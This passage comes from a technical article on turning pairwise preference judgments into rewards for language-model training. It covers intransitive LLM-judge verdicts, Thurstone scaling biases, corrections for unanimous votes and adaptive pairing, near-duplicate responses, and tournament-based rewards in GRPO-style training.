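The paper illustrates this with three responses in a cycle, each beating the next with probability 2/3. If the representation merges two of them, the averaged probabilities are all one half. Equal rewards fit these probabilities perfectly, so the whole excess loss, about 0.057 per pair, is embedding loss. If the representation separates all three, the embedding loss is zero, but the best rewards are still equal because of the cycle, so the same excess loss is now all agreement cost.

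The main theorem gives a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2)·c, with ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

Here e is the average squared difference between the judges' probabilities and the averaged probabilities that the representation preserves, and c is the chance that three random responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least 1/2 + δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a very lopsided contest. Refining the representation lowers e and raises a lower bound on c. In the three-response cycle, where each response is drawn at random and so is sometimes compared with itself, the bound is 0.012 and the true excess loss is 0.038.

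But counting cycles misses much of the problem. The four-response example has no cycle, so the bound is zero when the representation separates all four responses. Yet the best Bradley–Terry fit has an average excess loss of about 0.063 per pair, more than in the cyclic example. The theorem wouldn't apply to this fit either, because it covers only rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than the averaged probabilities. The fit predicts that A beats D 79% of the time, while the true figure is 55%.

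The paper tests the decomposition on synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot dialogues. As the representation gained dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size. The shift from embedding loss to agreement cost is convincing, but the intermediate minimum is less convincing as a general law. A finer representation can always reproduce the rewards of a coarser one by giving the newly separated responses equal scores, so refining the representation can't raise the lowest achievable total. The minimum probably reflects how the experiments obtained the rewards. The reward model was fitted by gradient descent, which may have stopped short of the optimum, and the DPO rewards were averages of the implicit rewards of a policy that stayed fixed. Developers therefore have little reason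 to choose a coarser representation to avoid disagreement, though with limited data they might prefer one for other reasons.

### How often preferences are intransitive

Real preference data violate transitivity, but the published rates measure different things. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three model judges on long answers to questions. It counted a set of three answers only if two of the verdicts formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, which the third verdict could contradict. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 4.7% of these sets, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. A judge who flipped a coin would do so in half of them. The paper doesn't report how many sets it tested, so the precision of these figures is unclear.

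LLM judges are less consistent when the choice is hard. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found intransitive verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo in all four scenarios it tested, generally more of them when the models being compared were close in quality. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo was even less consistent. Part of this inconsistency could be noise, since near-ties produce cycles in single verdicts even when the underlying probabilities fit Bradley–Terry exactly.

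Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to separate noise from real violations. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items (1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples) in each of four tasks. The tasks were to pick the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should sacrifice. The models judged each pair repeatedly, with four wordings and in both orders. Chawla and colleagues compared the observed violations of strong stochastic transitivity with those that sampling noise would produce if each item had a single score. In nearly every combination of model and task, the observed violations were too large to be noise, and significant intransitivity remained when the wording and order were held fixed.

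DeepSeek-R1 14B violated strong stochastic transitivity in roughly 1,100 triples of cities, or 5.7% of the total. Among triples that included Denver, the rate was 13.8%. The model seemed to switch between several rankings, some placing Denver third in the country and one placing it 41st. This is confusion about a fact, so intransitive verdicts don't always reflect a conflict of values. Replacing a crowd with one model judge also doesn't guarantee a consistent table, since a single model can produce conflicting rankings just as a pool of judges can.

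Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings to each set of verdicts. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. The estimated number of rankings is less reliable than the finding that there is more than one. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas, the estimate was 4.9, close to the maximum of five, and in tests on artificial data the method became less reliable with five rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could also look like several rankings.

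Searching for any cycle at all gives a more dramatic but less informative figure. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated performance measures, such as accuracy and running time, as voters on which language model is better. It found at least one majority cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a well-known knowledge test. But the search covered every set of three measures out of six, which gave it many chances to find a cycle in each subject, and there was little reason to expect the measures to agree.

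None of these rates transfers directly to human judges. The most relevant human evidence is Chawla and colleagues' analysis of existing answers to the moral dilemmas, where the mixture model found three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favored sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored sparing doctors and executives over them, and the remaining 15% had a third order. If those groups are real, the pooled votes used to train a reward model would contain the kind of disagreement that can give the three scores different winners. Violations alone don't establish how often the winners would differ, because many involve responses that no score would rank first.

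## Measurement biases known from psychometric scaling

Psychologists were turning pairwise judgments into scores decades before anyone trained a language model on them, and they found several errors that such scores tend to contain. Some errors put the wrong response first, while others keep the order but make the gaps between scores too large or too small. The second kind also affects training, because training uses the size of the gaps.

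### Thurstone's law

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single fixed score. The older model that Thurstone proposed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) gives each item two numbers. A judge's impression of an item, such as a handwriting specimen, varies from one occasion to the next. Thurstone describes these impressions with a normal distribution that has a mean m and a spread d (its standard deviation). The judge forms an impression of both items and picks the one that seems better at that moment. The difference between two normal variables is also normal, so

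P(i beats j) = Φ((m_i − m_j)/d_ij), with d_ij² = d_i² + d_j² − 2c·d_i·d_j,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and c is the correlation between the two impressions.

If every pair had its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than observed proportions. Thurstone therefore listed five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. Case I has one observer and the same correlation for every pair, and needs at least five items. Case II extends the law to a group of judges who each see every pair once. Case III assumes the correlation is zero, Case IV also assumes that the spreads differ only moderately, and Case V assumes they are all equal.

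Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected Case IV to be the most useful. But Case V became the most popular version, as Tsukida and Gupta note, and it underlies the least-squares scores described earlier. Mosteller showed that Case V requires equal correlations, which need not be zero. This makes the assumption more plausible, since a judge in a generous mood may rate everything a little higher. Bradley–Terry makes a similar assumption of equal spreads, with a slightly different distribution.

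### When one response has a larger spread

A larger spread moves a response's win rates closer to one half. Suppose three responses have means of 0, 1 and 2, and the difference between any two of them has a spread of 1. A fourth response, X, has a mean of 2.5 but three times the spread of each of the others.

| Opponent's mean | X's win rate | X's win rate with an ordinary spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
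| 1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

In a second paper in 1951, Mosteller studied what happens when one item's spread differs from the rest and the analyst assumes Case V anyway. The method spaces all the other items correctly and misplaces only that one.

Case V converts each win rate into an estimated gap with the inverse of Φ, then averages each response's gaps to estimate its position. If the differences between X and other responses have k times the ordinary spread, every estimated gap involving X is the true gap divided by k. X's estimated distance from the average of the other responses is therefore also the true distance divided by k. The gaps among the other n − 1 responses are all multiplied by the same factor, (n − 1 + 1/k)/n, because each of their averages includes exactly one gap with X.

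In the example, k is about 2.24. X is really 1.5 above the average of the others, but Case V puts it only 0.67 above. The best ordinary response, with a mean of 2, comes out 0.86 above, so it wrongly ranks ahead of X, and more votes would not correct this. The error also helps a divisive response that is worse than average, by moving it up towards the middle.

Mean win probability also wrongly ranks the best ordinary response above X, though narrowly (0.743 to 0.735). Mean log-odds does so by a wider margin (1.69 to 1.11). The Copeland score ranks X first. Under Thurstone's law, it always ranks the response with the highest m_i first, because P(i beats j) is above one half exactly when m_i is greater than m_j, whatever the spreads. This is probably the best psychometric argument for counting majorities.

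In the four-response example, A looks like an extreme case of a large spread, because it wins 55% of the time against both C and D although C is far better than D. If C and D are two units apart, A's differences from them would need a spread of about 80 units for its two win rates to agree to within one percentage point. A win rate of 55% would then put A's mean about ten units above theirs. Thurstone's law can also reproduce the contests among B, C and D exactly, if B has about three times the spread of C and D. The means then follow the majority order A, B, C, D.

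That fit is weak evidence that A is the best response. With four items and unequal spreads, the law has six unknowns to match six proportions, so it can fit many tables closely. The law also assumes a normal distribution, which is the wrong shape for a pool in which 55% of the judges put A first and 45% put it last. Thurstone himself thought it safe to assume a normal distribution for a group of judges unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of an item.

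When a group is split over response A, its average rating of A depends on how strongly each side feels. If A's supporters place it 2 units above the other responses and its opponents place it 4 units below, the average is 0.7 below. If the supporters place it 4 above and the opponents 2 below, the average is 1.3 above. Both situations produce the same votes. Case V gives A a middling score because its results are near even, but pairwise votes can't show whether that score is too low or too high.

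Statisticians have long had methods that drop the assumption of equal spreads. Gulliksen (1951), in *A Least Squares Solution for Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons*, argued that there were many occasions to use one. Reward models that estimate a range of scores for each response apply a similar idea to language models. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested these reward models on jailbreaks.

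Unequal correlations between judges' impressions of different responses cause a related error. Suppose one response is a lightly edited copy of another and is better by half a unit. If judges' impressions of the two were independent, the edited copy would win 69% of the time. If the impressions have a correlation of 0.9, the spread of the difference falls from 1 to 0.32 and the copy wins 94% of the time, because judges easily notice a small improvement when everything else is the same. An average of win probabilities or log-odds counts this as a large improvement, so the copy can overtake a better response that has no near-duplicate to beat. Majority counting records one win whether the copy wins 69% or 94% of the time.

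### Win rates squeeze the top of the scale

Even when every response has the same spread, a win rate can't rise above 1, so equal improvements in quality raise it by less and less as it approaches 1. The table shows Bradley–Terry scores and the win rates they give against a fixed opponent with a score of 0.

| Score | Win rate | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
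| 2 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

Win rate puts the responses in the right order, but its spacing affects training. With β = 0.1 and win rate as the reward, training multiplies the odds of writing the response at 1 rather than the one at 0 by about 10. For the response at 4 over the one at 3, the factor is 1.34. Once a model's responses usually beat the opponent, improving them further adds little reward. If log-odds were the reward, the factor would be the same for every one-point step.

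For whole models, the squeeze can also change the order, because a model's win rate is an average over many responses. Suppose one model's responses always score 2, while another's score 4 on 70% of prompts and 0 on the rest. The second model has the higher average score, 2.8, but wins only 84% of comparisons against the fixed opponent, while the first wins 88%. A developer who mainly wants to avoid bad answers may be happy with this, but the preference for consistency comes from the shape of the curve and the choice of opponent. Against an opponent with a score of 4, the second model would have the higher win rate, 36% compared with 12% for the first.

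Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, describe the same problem in studies of image quality. They say that counting votes usually gives the right order but not the size of the differences. They cite an experiment in which scaled scores agreed with people's direct ratings more closely than vote counts did.

Scaling restores the spacing on average, but the estimates at the top remain noisy. To separate the responses at 3 and 4 by two standard errors, a developer would need about 290 votes on each against the opponent at 0. If judges compared the two directly, about 15 votes would be enough. In their simulations, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found that scaling became especially unreliable when one of two neighbouring items beat the other more than 91% of the time. They therefore advise comparing items of similar quality.

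### Unanimous votes and how to correct them

Thurstone warned that observed proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable, so a fit should not weight them equally. His weight for a proportion P is φ(z)²/(P(1 − P)), where z = Φ⁻¹(P), Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and φ is its density. This gives 0.55 about nine times the weight of 0.99.

In the four-response example, these weights change the winner from C to B. The unweighted fit on Thurstone's scale puts C first. With his weights, and A fixed at 0, B scores 0.20, C 0.01 and D −0.59. C's first place under mean log-odds therefore depends on leaving out a precaution that Thurstone recommended in his original paper.

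The problem is worst when all the judges agree, because the log-odds are then infinite, as is the distance on Thurstone's scale. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk point out that an infinite distance is certainly wrong, but that the votes don't show what the right distance is. If 20 judges compare C with D, there is an 82% chance that C wins 20 to 0. Suppose it does, and every other contest comes out exactly as expected: A wins each of its contests 11 to 9, and B beats C by 12 to 8 and D by 18 to 2. The common remedies then give these scores:

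| Treatment | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move half a vote from C to D | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.02 | C |
| Clip C's win rate at 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.78 | B |
| Drop the contest between C and D | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.30 | B |
| Add one vote to each side of every contest | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.83 | C |
| Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.41 | B |

The first four rows show mean log-odds after the correction, and the last row shows a fitted reward centred on zero. The developer's choice of correction determines whether B or C wins, although it may look like a minor detail of data cleaning.

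Dropping the contest discards the strongest evidence in the data, which is that every judge preferred C. Tsukida and Gupta call it too heavy-handed. Here it moves C from first place to third, below A. Dropping unanimous contests also makes strong preferences in the remaining data look weaker than they are. If the true win rate on a pair is 0.95, 20 judges are unanimous about 36% of the time, and in the other samples the average share who prefer the stronger option is only 0.92.

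**Adding half a vote.** Tsukida and Gupta recommend half a vote to anyone who uses this type of correction, but say that no amount is best in general. The corrected value depends on the number of judges as well as their preferences. A 3–0 result becomes log-odds of 1.61, a 20–0 result 3.66 and a 100–0 result 5.29. With 20 judges, the correction is nearly unbiased at a true win rate of 0.95, where the corrected log-odds average 2.96 and the true value is 2.94. At 0.99 it understates the gap, averaging 3.52 when the true value is 4.60.

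A single vote could also change the result. If one of the 20 judges had picked D, no correction would be needed, C's log-odds against D would be 2.94, and B would come first. The chance of exactly one judge picking D is 17%.

Clipping caps extreme values so that they don't dominate the average, but every preference beyond the cap then looks equally strong. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn that this biases the estimates. The cap also affects the order here, since B comes first with a cap of 0.95 but C would come first with a cap of 0.96.

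In this example, D's nine votes against A keep the maximum likelihood scores finite. Some bias remains because a unanimous vote sets a lower limit on the plausible distance between two items but no upper limit.

A developer can also start with a **prior**, an assumption about which scores are plausible, and let the votes revise it. A simple way to do this is to add the same number of votes to both sides of every contest. The strength of the prior can change the ranking. C still comes first with two extra votes on each side, but B comes first with three.

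Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk measured some of these biases in 1,000 simulated experiments. They gave six items true scores of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, on a scale where a gap of 1 means that 75% of judges prefer the better item and a gap of 2 means 91%. Maximum likelihood overestimated the distances on average, because unanimous votes pushed the estimated scores apart. Dropping the unanimous votes caused the distances to be underestimated. A prior that favoured moderate distances reduced the bias.

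They built this prior from the data. For each pair, they calculated how likely each possible distance was given the votes, first changing any unanimous result to the nearest one with some disagreement. They then averaged these likelihoods over all pairs and added a small constant so that the prior would not rule out unusual distances. In further simulations with five items, errors could be very large with fewer than 20 judges, and the prior helped most with small samples.

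Some priors work less well. Tsukida and Gupta suggested one that treats the true scores as draws from a standard normal distribution, and it gave consistently good results in their simulations with 25 judges per pair. When Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk tested it, it made the confidence intervals much narrower but introduced a large error. This was probably because their items were further apart than is likely under this prior, so it pulled the scores too close together. A confidence interval may therefore be narrow more because of the prior than because of the judgments.

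Correcting only extreme records may also be too weak. *Paired Comparison*, a note on rating sports teams, adjusted only the records of teams that had won or lost every game. With an adjustment of 0.3 points, early ratings were still much more spread out than later ones based on more games. Raising the adjustment to 0.5 made little difference.

With mean log-odds, the treatment of unanimous votes can change both the order and the spacing. When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood keeps the Borda order, so the exaggerated distances affect only the spacing. Adding the same number of votes to both sides of every contest doesn't change that order either. Mean win probability and the Copeland score need no correction, because a 20–0 result counts as 1.

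### Adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Comparing items of similar quality gives more information per vote. Education researchers have applied this idea to exam marking, where judges compare pairs of essays or portfolios instead of giving marks. In adaptive comparative judgment, software uses the results so far to pair pieces of work that seem close in quality. (Developers can also choose pairs adaptively when they collect preference data.)

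Adaptive comparative judgement at first seemed very reliable. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 essays and 23 judges. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a project in which 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons between 357 design portfolios. That was less than 6% of the possible pairs, and the reported reliability was 0.95.

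These figures are scale separation reliabilities, which estimate how much of the variance in the fitted scores reflects real differences in quality. In Kimbell's example, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical uncertainty of 0.67, which gives a reliability of about 1 − (0.67/3)², or 0.95. The statistic therefore rises if something stretches the scores without increasing their estimated uncertainty proportionally. With an uncertainty of 0.8, for example, the reliability would be about 0.72 if the scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, and about 0.97 if they had a standard deviation of 4.5.

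Adaptive pairing can exaggerate the spread of scores. Bramley and Wheadon (2015, *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*) showed by simulation that the method could produce reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data.

A better check is to have two separate teams judge the same work. Kimbell reports such a test with International Baccalaureate essays. The reported reliability was 0.95, but the two teams' scores correlated at only 0.64. In two earlier studies of mathematics work, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, with reliabilities of around 0.9. Adaptive pairing may not explain all of the gap in the essay study, since the teams may have valued different things in an essay. According to *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, the reliability statistic can also be too high when judges disagree about what counts as better. It is therefore especially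 misleading for a pool of judges like the one in the four-response example.

Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, explain how adaptive pairing stretches the spread of scores. When two strong essays are compared, one has to win, and with few comparisons the fitted model gives the winner a very high score for beating a strong opponent. Adaptive pairing produces many such comparisons. The same set of results gives the same scores under random or adaptive pairing, but adaptive pairing makes extreme sets of results more likely.

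They compare this to an experiment that stops after a fixed number of successes. Someone who tosses a fair coin until the first head and divides the number of heads by the number of tosses gets 0.69 on average. The formula would be unbiased if the number of tosses were fixed in advance, but the stopping rule makes the estimate too high.

Hamilton and Tawn also reanalysed an experiment with 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. In one part, 18 judges compared the essays in pairs chosen adaptively, with about 14 judgments per essay. In another, 16 different judges compared the same essays in random pairs, with about 13 judgments per essay. The combined data also include a small set of essays that judges compared in nearly every pairing, and they give a better idea of the true range. The table shows the standard deviation of the fitted scores under several corrections.

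| Correction | Adaptive | Random | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| Firth's general bias correction | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Adjustment based on each essay's share of wins | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Extra quarter-win and quarter-loss against an imaginary average essay | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Extra 0.3 wins and losses, spread over all other essays | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Extra 0.5 wins and losses, spread over all other essays | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

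Every correction gives a plausible range of scores when pairs are random, but most leave the scores far too spread out when pairs are adaptive. The adjustment based on the share of wins, which is the default in a widely used platform, fails because adaptive pairing gives strong essays strong opponents. Even the best essays then win not much more than half their comparisons, so the correction barely affects them. Spreading the extra votes over all the other essays works better because it also limits the gaps between essays that were never compared.

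No single number of extra votes suits every design, though. The half-win that worked best for the adaptive data shrank the scores from the random data too much. Hamilton and Tawn propose a bootstrap correction instead. The analyst fits the scores, treats them as true, and simulates the experiment 40 times with the same pairing rule. The analyst then calculates how far the new estimates drift from the original scores on average, and subtracts that drift from the original scores. In simulations with 100 items and 20 comparisons per item, this brought the bias close to zero under both random and adaptive pairing. The correction requires knowing the exact pairing rule, which was not available for the essay experiment.

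Another solution is to make the pairing less adaptive. The algorithm in the portfolio project paired work about 0.67 apart in log-odds, so the stronger piece would win two times out of three. Kimbell reports that the software's developers ran later simulations and recommended a gap of 1.5 to 2.5. They also advised against trusting the reliability figure until each piece had been through at least 15 rounds with the smaller gap, or 12 with the larger. Bramley, whose simulations had exposed the problem, agreed that a gap of 1.5 was sensible but still questioned whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble, since random pairing gives a secure result with somewhat more judgments.

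Adaptive pairing seems to affect the spacing more than the order. In the simulations in *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement*, an adaptive method and random pairing recovered the true order about equally well from the same number of comparisons. Hamilton and Tawn warn that the bias may also change the order, which is plausible when two items have been compared with very different sets of items.

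The stretched spacing would be a problem for preference training even if the order were perfect. In the essay experiment, the uncorrected scores from adaptive pairs were about three times as spread out as those from the combined data. If a developer trained on rewards stretched by that much, the model would move away from the reference policy as though the KL weight were a third of its intended value.

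## Which responses are compared, and tournaments during training

The training target depends on the opponent distribution μ as well as the transform. In the four-response example, B has the highest mean win probability and C has the highest mean log-odds. Removing D puts A first on both measures, even though no judge has changed a vote.

D does not have to disappear completely to have this effect. Suppose D makes up a certain share of the opponents that A, B and C face, and the rest divides equally between the other two. The winner then depends on that share:

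| Score | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win probability | D below 6.7% | D from 6.7% to 52.6% | D above 52.6% |
| Mean log-odds | D below 4.7% | D from 4.7% to 14.5% | D above 14.5% |
| Copeland score | D at any share below 100% | never | never |

So a developer who always averages win probabilities can still end up with any of the three. Collecting many poor responses favours C, which beats them most often, and filtering them out favours A.

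When every response faces the same single opponent, all increasing transforms give the same order, so the winner depends only on which opponent is used. If the opponent is A or B, A comes first. If it is C, B comes first with 0.60, and if it is D, C comes first with 0.99.

The same dependence carries over to a fitted reward model. If the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from μ, the pair i and j comes up in proportion to μ_i·μ_j, and the condition for the best Bradley–Terry fit becomes

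Σ μ_j · σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ μ_j · P_ij, summed over j ≠ i.

The rewards then follow the mean win probability against μ, with self-comparisons counting as ties. If the developer chooses pairs differently, each response may be compared with a different mix of responses, and the fit need not match a Borda count over any single set.

### Near-duplicates

Copies of a response change μ without anyone intending it. If the four-response example has three near-identical versions of D instead of one, and every pair is compared equally often, B's mean win probability rises to 0.75 but C's rises to 0.764. C therefore comes first, even though the copies add almost no new information about what the judges want.

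Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call such copies approximate clones. These are responses that lie close together by some measure of distance and that every judge values almost equally, such as two answers that differ by one synonym. The paper proves that adding a clone can substantially change the rewards learned by the standard reward fit. Real datasets are likely to contain clones, since models often write similar answers and crowd workers choose their own questions. Someone could also add them on purpose to manipulate the result.

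Their remedy, the weighted maximum likelihood estimator, gives less weight to responses that resemble others in the dataset and more weight to unusual ones. The fitted rewards then reproduce each response's weighted average win rate instead of its unweighted one. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding near-duplicates barely changes these rewards, which is a stronger guarantee than keeping the same winner. In a case study where language models judged model-written answers to one prompt, adding clones shifted the standard fit much more than the weighted fit.

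In the example, an ideal weighting would give the three copies of D the combined weight of one, and B would come first again. With this method, the number of copies no longer affects the result, but the developer still has to choose which distinct responses to include, and without D the winner is A.

The guarantee also assumes that judges' values change only gradually with the distance between responses. But adding "not" to an answer can reverse its meaning while leaving most of its words unchanged and perhaps barely moving it in the distance measure.

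Duplicates are easier to handle when responses have a short final answer. In *Joint Consistency*, Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026) select an answer to a maths problem from many written solutions, several of which often reach the same answer. They average the comparisons within each group of solutions that share an answer, so an answer that appears several times doesn't count as several opponents.

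Counting majorities protects only partly against copies. Copies can't displace a Condorcet winner, but they can change which response comes first when there isn't one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, so that A, B and C have two wins each. Adding a copy of B puts A first, because A gains a third win, while B gains only half a win from the tie with its copy and C gains nothing.

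### Opponents from the model being trained

Many recent methods draw the opponents from the model itself, so μ changes during training. Early on, the model often writes D, so B and C score highly by beating it. As D becomes rare, that advantage shrinks.

In the four-response example, A's mean win probability against the model's own responses is 0.55 − 0.05·π(A), however the model divides the remaining probability among B, C and D. The average win probability across the model's responses is always one half, because every win for one response is a loss for another. A is therefore above average until the model writes only A. Without a KL penalty, training against fixed, equally common opponents ends with the model writing only B, while training against the model's current responses ends with it writing only A.

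The penalty makes the difference less extreme. With β = 0.1 and fixed opponents, the optimal policy is the one IPO gave, with B at 44% and A at 21%. If the opponents come from the model, the policy must be optimal against its own responses, and it produces A about 42% of the time, B 35%, C 20% and D 2%.

Because the average reward is constant, the reward curve doesn't show whether the model is improving. However much a model improves, it still wins half its comparisons with itself. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore use training rewards only to check that the reward computation works, and judge the model on a separate benchmark.

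### Comparing responses within a group

The usual training method in these experiments is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the AI company DeepSeek. For each prompt, the model writes a group of N responses. Each one receives a reward r_i and then an advantage,

a_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

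In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose having a judge model compare responses with each other instead of scoring each one separately. They argue that separate scores work badly once the model being trained is good, because the scores crowd together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. In an example from their training, the judge's random variation was about as large as the differences between responses. Dividing by the scores' small standard deviation then amplifies the noise.

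*IRPM* notes that turning pairwise verdicts into a reward for each response ordinarily requires comparing every pair. The computation required is an obstacle, since a group of eight responses has 28 pairs, a group of 16 has 120, and the judge must read two full responses for each pair.

### Five tournament formats

ArenaRL, published in January 2026 by researchers at Alibaba, tests five ways to use fewer comparisons. The tasks are open-ended, such as planning a trip, and the model searches for information before it answers. The judge reads two complete attempts, including the reasoning and the searches, and scores each.

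- A round robin compares every pair and ranks responses by their share of wins.
- Anchor-based ranking compares each response only with an anchor, the response the model writes when it always picks the likeliest next word.
- Seeded single elimination uses the anchor comparisons to rank the group provisionally, then runs a knockout in which the top seed meets the bottom seed.
- Double elimination starts from a random draw and removes a response after two defeats.
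- A Swiss-system tournament plays a fixed number of rounds between responses with the same record so far, and breaks ties by the number of wins of past opponents.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each format, using groups of eight. The last column shows how often the trained model beat a fixed set of reference answers on 250 travel queries. Before this training, the figure was 16.4%.

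| Format | Comparisons per group of eight | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor-based | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded elimination nearly matched the round robin with half as many comparisons. The table measures the trained model's performance, not how closely each format's ranking agrees with the round robin's, although Zhang and colleagues describe the result as almost the same ranking accuracy. With 250 queries, chance alone can move a win rate near 30% by about three percentage points. The data therefore support the exact order of the formats less strongly than the claim that seeded elimination performs nearly as well with fewer comparisons.

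Group size affected the win rate more than tournament format did. With seeded elimination, the win rate was 20.8% for groups of two, 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of 16. Seeded elimination among 16 responses takes 30 comparisons, about as many as a round robin among eight, so a developer may do better to generate more responses and compare each one less often, although generating 16 responses takes twice as much compute as generating eight.

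ArenaRL also did far better than GRPO trained on absolute scores, 41.8% to 16.4%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the judge that gave the absolute scores read only the final answer, while the tournament judge also read the steps that led to it.

The four-response example shows why the draw matters in a knockout. Suppose one vote from a randomly chosen judge settles each match. A has a 55% chance in every match, so it wins the tournament 30% of the time under any draw. The favourite changes with the first round:

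| First round | A wins | B wins | C wins | D wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–D and B–C | 30% | 39% | 28% | 3% |
| A–C and B–D | 30% | 47% | 21% | 3% |
| A–B and C–D | 30% | 27% | 42% | 0.3% |

Seeding makes the draw less arbitrary, but it brings in the anchor's influence, because the seeds come from comparisons with a single opponent.

### Repeated knockouts

*Tournament-GRPO*, from May 2026, uses repeated random draws instead of seeding. It shuffles eight responses, runs a knockout, and gives each response one point for every round it wins. It repeats this M times and adds up the points. Each knockout takes seven judge calls. In another version, the judge reads four responses at once and picks two to advance.

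Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, with a 72-billion-parameter model as judge. They compared the knockout tournaments with pairwise win rate, which uses all 28 pairs, and with five ways of giving absolute marks. They scored the trained models on a benchmark for research reports.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time (hours) | Score after one epoch | Score after two epochs |
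|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute marks (average of five) | 8 or more | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Pairwise win rate | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

With the same 28 calls, four knockouts tied with pairwise win rate after one epoch (one pass through the training prompts) and led by 4.5 points after two. The advantage of comparison over absolute marks holds on average but not in every case, since the best absolute method reached 50.7 after two epochs, level with pairwise win rate.

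Each row comes from a single training run, and the results vary too much to identify a best number of knockouts. Three knockouts had the highest score of the four settings after one epoch and the lowest after two epochs. Yang and colleagues attribute such changes to an interaction between the tournament's structure and the stage of training, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain them.

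A second judge model, not used in training, gave better evidence. After one epoch, it scored every tournament variant tested between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for pairwise win rate and at most 33.5 for absolute marks. Repeating the evaluation three times changed the scores very little, but this tests the consistency of the judge, not of the training. On a benchmark of medical questions, the gap nearly disappeared. Two knockouts scored 52.5 and pairwise win rate scored 51.7, while the other three settings scored slightly below it.

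Surprisingly, knockouts beat comparing every pair, even though they use fewer comparisons. They devote more of their calls to strong responses, where the distinctions may be more useful. The method also reshuffles the responses before every round, while the paper mentions no correction for presentation order in the pairwise baseline. Part of the advantage could therefore come from less position bias.

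### Live opponents

*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses tournaments for maths problems where a program can check the final answer. If all eight solutions to a problem are right, or all are wrong, they have the same reward and every advantage is zero. A judge model compares the written solutions only in these groups, which make up about 45% of the total. The judge is also given the correct answer.

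The solutions finish at different times, so the method compares each new one with the best, median and worst of those already finished. For a group of eight, this takes at most 1 + 2 + 5 × 3 = 18 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. For a group of 16, it would take 42 instead of 120.

Raw win rates would mislead here because different solutions face different opponents. Under Bradley–Terry, a solution with a score of 2 wins only 38% of its comparisons with opponents at 2.5, while a weaker solution with a score of 1 wins 73% against opponents at 0. Zhou and colleagues therefore fit Bradley–Terry scores, which account for each opponent's strength, and add a squared penalty to keep the scores finite.

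This correction depends on the Bradley–Terry model being roughly true. In the four-response example, a fit to comparisons with D alone would put C first, and a fit to comparisons with C alone would put B first. Choosing opponents by their earlier results can also exaggerate the differences between fitted scores, as it did for adaptively paired essays, though the penalty counteracts this. The penalty limits the score of a new response with three comparisons more than that of an established opponent with many.

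The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral and averaged its results over six benchmarks in maths, science and programming:

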